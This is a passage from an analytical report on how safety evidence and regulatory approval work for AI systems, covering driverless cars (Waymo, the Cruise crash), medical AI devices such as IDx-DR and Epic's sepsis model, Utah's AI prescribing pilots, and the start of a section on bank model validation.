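| Average American driver | 1.09 | 275 million |
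| Half the average | 0.55 | 550 million |
| One death per 10 million hours, at 25 mph | 0.40 | 750 million |
| Average driver, counting only cyclists (4% of deaths, as in the example) | 0.04 | 6.9 billion |

The figure in the third row is an indicative target from the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. The table has no row for the careful and competent driver because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

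Many cars that are safer than the average driver would also fail this test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. A developer can continue the test after a death, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles after one death and 580 million after two. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take enough driving to produce about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the average rate. These figures hold only if the software and the roads stay the same.

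### What can stand in for miles

Less severe crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so a fleet can be compared with human drivers sooner by counting them. If human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles, a fleet needs less than a million miles without one to show that it does better. But a lower injury rate doesn't guarantee a lower death rate. A car with half as many injury crashes as human drivers, each three times as likely to be fatal, would kill 50% more people.

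Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare situation thousands of times and rerun it after each software change. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat fatal human mistakes. But every crash in the sample began with a human mistake, so the simulations could not reveal mistakes that only software makes.

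Expert argument can cover hazards that have never occurred on the road or in a simulator, if an expert thinks of them, but it can't establish how often they will occur. Formal proof helps with parts of the software, but not with recognizing a cyclist, because, as noted earlier, nobody can define one in terms of pixels.

### How a safety case works

Developers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case. They start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until a test or an analysis can support each. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, then uses crash statistics as a check afterwards.

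UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety argument must cover and calls for independent assessment, but does not set an acceptable level of risk. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part has failed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the machine-learning parts, including their training data.

Here is how one claim might lead down to its evidence, with invented numbers:

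1. The car poses no unreasonable risk in its service area.
2. It does not turn right across a cyclist's path when a careful driver would have waited.
3. It detects any cyclist within 15 metres, it waits once it has detected one, and it can stop in time.
4. In tests, the detector missed nobody in 30,000 encounters, the software waited in all of 100,000 simulated turns, and the car stopped within 5.4 metres on a track.

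At 20 km/h, a car covers 2.8 metres during a half-second delay and another 2.6 metres while braking firmly, so 15 metres leaves a good margin for stopping. By the 3/r rule, 30,000 encounters without a miss give 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one cyclist in 10,000.

An assessor should then work back up from the evidence to the claim. If the fleet meets a million cyclists a year at right turns, one miss in 10,000 still allows 100 misses a year, and the developer has to show why few of those would end in a collision. The assessor should also look for reasons why the evidence might not support the claim, such as counting ten images of the same cyclist as ten encounters. Under ISO 21448, the assessor would ask about cyclists hidden by low sun or a parked van, and under ISO/PAS 8800, whether the training data include cargo bikes. UL 4600 also requires the developer to choose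 measurements that would expose a false claim once the cars are in use, such as how often the cars brake hard near cyclists.

The person who writes a safety case usually wants it accepted, which is a reason for independent assessment. But an independent assessor can also miss a hazard.

### Who approves the car

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal standards and can investigate and demand a recall, but nobody has to approve a car before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none covers how well an automated car drives. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, describes NHTSA's June 2026 proposal to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive. The cars would still have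 to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA called whether they brake at the right moment "an independent question".

A maker whose car lacks a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from federal safety standards. To grant one, NHTSA must generally find that the car is at least as safe as a car that meets the standards. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, received an exemption in the summer of 2026. Karl Bode reports on Techdirt that NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without following the rules.

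In June, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates had objected that a voluntary scheme was not enough. In July the government was working on requirements for how automated cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). States can also require permits, as California does, though other states require much less.

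The European Union uses type approval, in which a national authority examines the design and tests or inspects examples before the maker can sell the car. The approval is then valid in every member state. The 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the maker to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They include an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours, which the maker can replace with another measure that it can justify. As adopted, the rules allowed approval only in small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year.

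On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum added identical requirements to two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Countries in the 1958 treaty, which include EU members, Britain and Japan, recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, which covers the United States, China and Canada, does not provide for this recognition. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, would have to write its own rule before the requirements became American law.

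| | United States | European Union | UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale | The maker | A national authority | A national authority (1958 agreement) or each country's own procedure (1998 agreement) |
| Threshold for driving | No federal one | No unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk, and at least a competent and careful driver |
| State in late 2026 | Federal driving rules in preparation | 2022 rules in use; UN rules supported | Adopted; expected to take effect in January 2027 |

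The UN rules require a safety case, an audited safety management system, virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after release, but they set no single performance figure (Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). In May, Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had interpreted the "competent and careful" standard, and different methods would be acceptable (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). One maker might model a reference driver's reaction time while another lists what a good driver does in each situation, and they could reach different conclusions about the same car.

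Mutual recognition makes it important which authority approves a car. According to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Britain told Switzerland that the draft's provisions on the competence of authorities applied only to countries that grant approvals, not to those that receive approved cars. A maker could therefore look for the least demanding authority, much as medical-device makers can look for a lenient notified body.

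### What the crash records show

Nearly all the good evidence on driverless cars concerns Waymo, because it publishes its mileage and its competitors do not. Three analyses matter most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers, is the largest peer-reviewed one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The third is on Waymo's website, where the company updates its figures.

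| | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Peer-reviewed | Submitted to a journal in July 2026 | Methods peer-reviewed, latest figures not |
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Main result, compared with human drivers | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections 96% lower (87–99%) | Crashes worth reporting to the police 68% lower (60–75%) | Injury crashes 82% lower (79–85%); serious or fatal crashes 95% lower (85–99%) |
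| Crashes with cyclists | Injury crashes significantly lower | 19% higher (from 62% lower to 269% higher) | Injury crashes 86% lower (74–94%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Those in the last column are rough calculations from Waymo's published counts, and they treat the human rate as exact. The three analyses draw on many of the same crashes, so they are not independent confirmations.

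It takes a lot of driving to gather evidence about a small group, as the row on cyclists shows. Teoh and colleagues' data included three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo was much safer for them or much more dangerous. Waymo's larger data set has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65. So Waymo does not seem to resemble the invented fleet that endangers cyclists.

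Data on deaths are still limited. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, so a fleet no safer than people would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare death rates. Its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of vehicles that included an empty, stationary Waymo. These statistics include such crashes in the fleet's total regardless of who was at fault.

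How much safer Waymo's cars appear than human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues calculated that human drivers in the San Francisco area had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Both benchmarks exclude freeways. Waymo's own rate there, 0.67, is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' figure. This comparison is crude, since the two sources also count injuries differently. Part of the gap between the benchmarks arises because Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle,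 but its result depends more on modelling.

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty, which also complicates the comparison because fewer people were there to get hurt. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using federal reports on all operators, that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also 82% less common.

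Jang compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers'. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about one eighth as often as they were struck, whereas human drivers did both equally often. Jang used a language model to sort the crash descriptions, which the operators write, and this exposed a weakness in the data. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model, which was given only the text, identified this in seven.

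All these rates compare Waymo with actual drivers, so they show whether it is safer than the average driver but are weaker evidence of how it compares with a careful and competent one. Waymo uses a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulations, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was 32% of the average, so, roughly, a careful driver would need a crash rate below about a third of the average to beat it. Some careful drivers may manage that, since other people's mistakes cause many of the crashes involving both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

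IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The researchers had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, and they could not calculate a crash rate for any company other than Waymo.

### Recalls of cars with a good record

Despite these figures, Waymo has had to recall its whole fleet more than once, though a recall here usually means a software update. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways after three had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police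 car that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

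The crash statistics cover only surface streets, so the freeway ban does not contradict them. A certificate based on those statistics would also have to exclude freeways.

The school-bus case is harder to reconcile with a good record. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and said every car had been running the corrected software since 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The fleet was growing, so incidents would be expected to rise somewhat even if the correction had partly worked. But a careful driver stops for school buses, and a car that doesn't puts children at risk even if it has never hit one. Crash rates leave out such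 near misses, as well as the traffic jams and failures during power cuts that San Francisco has complained about.

### Cruise in 2023

On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

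On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city centre and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about six metres at roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was supposed to clear the lane after a minor side impact. No part had broken, so this was the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. The engineers concluded that an attentive human driver could not have avoided hitting her, but would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. In crash-rate statistics, the event counts as one injury crash that another driver started, even though the car failed badly compared with a careful and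 competent driver.

When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/r rule, ruling out such a hazard on the road would take 30 million to 300 million miles without an incident, far more than Cruise had driven without a driver, so someone had to think of the hazard in advance. A safety case might have caught it if it had covered what the car does after hitting a person and how it locates that person.

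Cruise lost its driverless permits partly because of how it described the crash to regulators. When its staff met them the next day, they played a video but did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and technical problems seem to have interrupted the video. The company's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended the permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November.

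Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reporting and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Waymo kept its permits and went on expanding, so Kalra's fear that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry did not come true.

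## Medical models and approval for an intended use

A medical model's intended use is the purpose for which its maker offers it. The maker must also state the indications for use, meaning the disease and the patients the model is for. In the United States, the FDA infers the intended use from the label, the advertising and anything else the maker says about the product. A company that sells a skin-lesion classifier only for filing photographs may therefore not be selling a medical device. If the company offers the same software to family doctors for deciding who needs a biopsy, it needs evidence about their patients, who have melanoma much less often than patients at a specialist clinic. Doctors may use an approved device for other purposes, but the FDA has not reviewed the evidence for those uses.

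### Three routes to the American market

Most makers use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety, and tests must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For software that reads scans, the maker can often show this by testing it on stored images.

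The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The maker has to show that the benefits probably outweigh the risks. The FDA then sets "special controls", requirements that later devices of the same kind must also meet. Those later devices can use the new device as their predicate.

Premarket approval, which protected Medtronic in the Riegel case, is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials of the device itself.

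IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in early September 2026.

| Route | What the maker has to show | AI-enabled devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | Benefits that probably outweigh the risks, for a new kind of device | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | 21 | 1.3% |

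The FDA warns that the list is not exhaustive. The share of devices from each regulatory route has hardly changed. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 devices on an earlier version, 96% of them from the 510(k) route. The list has since grown by 367 devices, 358 of them through the same route.

Equivalence to an earlier device, called the predicate, is weak evidence that a new device helps patients, because the predicate itself may never have been shown to help them. Small losses in performance can also add up. Suppose the FDA accepts any new detector whose sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, is within two percentage points of its predicate's. If the first detector finds 90% of tumours and each new one is compared with the one before it, the fifth new detector could find only 80%.

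### IDx-DR as a certification statement

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, a program now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a family doctor's staff do the screening. They photograph both eyes, and the program reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, so no doctor has to look at the pictures.

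In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report the trial behind that De Novo decision. The result fits the sentence with three blanks:

- The program detects more than mild retinopathy, or swelling in the central retina, in at least one eye (a).
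- It flags at least 85% of the patients who have the condition, which is its sensitivity, and clears at least 82.5% of those who do not, which is its specificity (b).
- The patients are at least 22 years old and have diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. Trained staff photograph them in a primary-care office with a Topcon NW400 camera (c).

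The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites. The staff who took the pictures had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the program's answers. IDx paid for the study, but an outside company locked the software before the trial began so that IDx could not alter it.

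Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the condition, and the program detected it in 173 of them. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, both above the thresholds.

The true sensitivity could still be below 85%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. A reader could easily take "exceeded 85%" to rule that out. The program comfortably passed the formal test, which used lower limits of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. IDx would have needed the same result in roughly three times as many patients with the condition to be 95% confident that the sensitivity was at least 85%.

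Abràmoff and colleagues also report that the program's sensitivity would have been 80.7% in the worst case, in which it was wrong about all forty people who had no complete grading from Wisconsin. The program rejected the photographs of another 33 people as too poor, and ten of those people had the condition. A clinic that sent such patients home instead of referring them to a specialist would miss these ten cases as well.

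A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Both figures can be correct, but only the trial's lower figure describes performance in the intended use. Part of the difference comes from the quality of pictures that novices take in a busy office. The trial also used a stricter reference standard, since the Wisconsin graders saw more than twice as much of each retina as the program did.

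The reliability of the program's referrals depends on the patients as much as on the camera. In the trial, 73% of the people whom the program flagged had the condition. With the same sensitivity and specificity, in a clinic where only one patient in ten has the condition, the program would correctly flag about 87 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 84, so just over half of its referrals would be right. A negative result also doesn't mean that a patient's eyes are healthy. The program was not meant to detect glaucoma, and it did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of that disease.

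When the maker of IDx-DR adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, it ran a new prospective study at eight primary-care sites, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Competitors could use IDx-DR as a predicate for 510(k) clearance, but the special controls for retinal software require clinical testing. One competitor, AEYE-DS, came to market this way, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of it with more than 1,200 patients. A hospital therefore can't judge how good the evidence for a device is from its regulatory route alone.

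### From accurate software to healthier patients

Evidence about a medical model can concern its technical accuracy, its diagnostic accuracy or its benefit to patients. A model is technically accurate if it processes its input correctly, for example by measuring a 4-millimetre spot as 4 millimetres. It is diagnostically accurate if its answers match patients' real conditions. It benefits patients if they live longer, see better or suffer less because the clinic uses it.

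The IDx-DR trial measured diagnostic accuracy, but screening saves sight only if patients also turn up for it, see a specialist after a positive result and receive treatment that works. ACCESS, a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes, tested the first two of these steps. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that everyone the clinic offered an AI examination completed it, compared with 22% of those it referred to an eye specialist. Accuracy figures would not show this large gain. But only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result then went to a specialist.

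Mammography software shows that a model can be accurate without benefiting patients. The FDA approved the first computer program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and most American clinics came to use such software. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and radiologists found the same number of cancers per 1,000 women either way.

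MASAI, a Swedish trial, provides much better evidence for a newer program. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

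In results published in 2025, the AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual procedure, and required 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers does not prove benefit, because some tumours would never have caused symptoms and treating them only does harm. The final analysis, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore counted interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them, and they tend to be more dangerous.

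The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the other group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). That is 12% fewer in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they did. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

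A Swedish clinic can therefore cut its reading work by nearly half without evidence of harm, and may also catch some dangerous cancers that would otherwise be missed. MASAI has not shown that fewer women die. Its result also applies only to one program used in one workflow. An American clinic, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, could not expect to save as much work.

### What the public files reveal

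Few listed devices have evidence of this kind. Siontis and colleagues examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, as reported by RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory specialists. According to the public documents, 505 devices (56%) had a clinical performance study and 218 (24%) had none. The documents were unclear about the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised, and many of the others tested the software on old patient records.

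In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lin and colleagues checked the FDA's public summaries of 691 devices for missing information. Nearly half of the summaries did not give the study design, more than 95% lacked patient demographics, and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes.

Information missing from a public summary may still have been in the application, because the FDA omits most of what applicants submit, as Carey points out in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The agency also maintains that its review of listed devices includes whether the study population was diverse enough for the intended use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. But a hospital with many elderly patients can't tell from most summaries whether the maker tested the device on any, so the certificate doesn't fully show that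 hospital which patients it covers.

In another 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues followed 950 devices after authorisation. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6%, in 182 recalls. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation, which suggests that better testing would have caught some of the faults. But publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may have more customers to notice faults, or investors who press them to launch early. Some devices may also have avoided recall because nobody checked them. As with Waymo's cars, a recall may require only a software update, so the number of recalls is a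 poor measure of harm.

### Epic's sepsis model

Some of the most widely used models are not on the list. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of a large share of American patients, included a sepsis model in it, and hundreds of hospitals switched the model on without any FDA review of its accuracy. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

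Wong and colleagues measured the model's overall performance as the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, and only one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

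Doctors recognise many cases of sepsis by themselves, so alerts are useful mainly for the cases they miss. The model helped even less with these, identifying only 183 patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so it partly predicted what doctors already suspected. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model did about as well as guessing when they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

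Even so, the model may have helped patients elsewhere. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with about 600 patients in an emergency department in Cleveland, where doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts for half of the patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and on average spent 1.6 more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial took place at only one hospital, and the pharmacists' involvement may explain much of the benefit. But it measured patient outcomes, and it suggests that a mediocre model can be worth using if the staff respond well.

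Epic released a revised model in 2022 that relied less on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Training locally should improve accuracy, but it also means hospitals run different versions, so a study at one hospital is weaker evidence about the others.

A 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. In 2022, the FDA published guidance that treats software for predicting sepsis as a device, and in 2024 it granted a De Novo request for a competing product, Sepsis ImmunoScore. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed parts of the guidance. FDA review might not have exposed the weakness of Epic's original model if Epic had submitted only its own favourable figures. The weakness was discovered only when outsiders tested the model on patients whom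 Epic had not chosen.

### Systems that converse and prescribe

IDx-DR accepts four photographs from a specified camera, but patients can type anything into a chatbot. A patient on a blood thinner may write that his stomach has been "a bit off", which could mean indigestion or a bleeding ulcer. Nobody can list all such messages, let alone the right response to each. As of July 2026, the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

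Since January 2026, Utah has allowed patients to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, a chatbot that asks about their health, checks a pharmacy database and can renew about 190 medicines for $4. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state has agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against the company behind Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract.

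The contract makes the problem smaller by barring the system from starting a new prescription, changing a treatment or handling controlled substances such as opioids. Although nobody can prove that the software recognises every bleeding ulcer, an engineer could prove that it never sends an opioid prescription, whatever the patient types, because a simple filter on its outputs is enough.

Utah relies on how often doctors agree with Doctronic's AI prescription refill system, and the published figures vary. Before the pilot produced any results, the company put agreement at 99.2%, Fortune (2026) reported. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company has since reported 97% agreement and no adverse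 events. These figures come from different cases and perhaps different definitions of agreement, so they may not conflict.

Agreement with doctors is also the wrong measure of safety. Suppose doctors would refuse three of every 100 renewals as dangerous. A program that renews everything would agree with them 97% of the time and catch none of the three. It would fail a test with separate thresholds for sensitivity and specificity, like those for IDx-DR.

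Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing that Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewal requests from January to September. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, thinks it has been too cautious and has passed uncontroversial cases to doctors. Passing on more cases makes the AI safer but less useful.

### Licensing a model like a clinician

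Doctors pass examinations and treat patients under supervision for years before they work alone within a field, and a medical board can take away their licence. No board tests a new doctor on every possible patient. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human.

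On 5 October 2026, Utah went a step further and let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. The system chooses a treatment and checks on them every week, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. The pilot is open only to adults, and the system can choose only creams and other topical treatments from a list approved in advance.

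Supervision loosens in three stages. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For roughly the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and physicians review them daily. After that, they check a weekly sample. The pilot ends after a year, on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

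Supporters can point out that supervised practice shows how real patients photograph themselves in a badly lit bathroom and which questions they misunderstand, which stored images can't. Acne is a sensible place to begin, since an ineffective cream does little harm and the patient can see within weeks that it isn't working. People also wait a long time for dermatologists, who could use the time saved to treat melanoma. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm that its AI's outputs cause.

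The comparison with a doctor's licence is weakest on scale, because a doctor with a bad habit harms only their own patients, while a software fault can affect everyone who uses it. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected to Doctronic on the grounds that a small error rate can harm many people. The early stages of the pilot include too few patients to rule that out. If none of Nolla's first 600 patients suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200 under the 3/r rule from road testing. At that rate, 500 people would be seriously harmed in a service with 100,000 patients.

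Examinations are also better evidence about people than about programs. We can expect a doctor who recognises acne in a textbook to notice that a sore on a patient's cheek is something else, because medical training covers both, but a model trained to classify acne may have learned nothing about sores. Nolla reports that it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch and that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but the 96% figure is open to the same doubt as Doctronic's.

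In another Utah pilot, the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines, and supervision depends on results as well as the number of decisions reviewed. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The two tests work better together than either would alone. If physicians disagree with a system 3% of the time, it has about one chance in eight of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second.

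The sharpest criticism has come from Utah's own Medical Licensing Board, over the Doctronic pilot. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch, and asked the state to suspend it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The members argued that every renewal is a new clinical decision, since doses, side effects and other medicines change. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the state's AI office could change or cancel the pilot if the system fell short of safety benchmarks. That was a good answer for the first stage, but the board objected mainly to what would follow. The state did include board members when it prepared the Nolla pilot.

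Independence is a further problem. The physicians who oversee Nolla's AI include the company's chief medical adviser, so the company is helping to evaluate its own AI. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, credited the Doctronic pilot with real safeguards but noted that the state had planned no independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review of that pilot.

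Utah may also lack the power to grant such a licence. It can waive its own rules but not federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. Under the contract, the arrangement is neither a state approval nor an endorsement. It is closer to a medical residency than to a licence, although residents have already completed medical school. Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded data on Doctronic's renewals before the launch.

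Nolla's monthly reports to the state cover how many patients it has served and any outcomes it has observed. Acne can clear up or flare without treatment, so measuring how much the AI's prescriptions helped would also require following similar patients who get their care another way.

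## Credit and investment models: soundness, fairness and internal validation

Banks validate their own models and rarely ask an outsider to certify them. Supervisors, public officials with the power to inspect banks, examine how well banks do this. The main exception is that a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own risk models, instead of standard formulas, to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses.

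### How a bank checks its own models

Much of the method comes from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. It is no longer in force, but many banks built their procedures on it. For a credit-scoring model, the main steps are:

1. The bank enters the model in an inventory, with its purpose, its owner and its known limits, and ranks it by how much damage an error could do.
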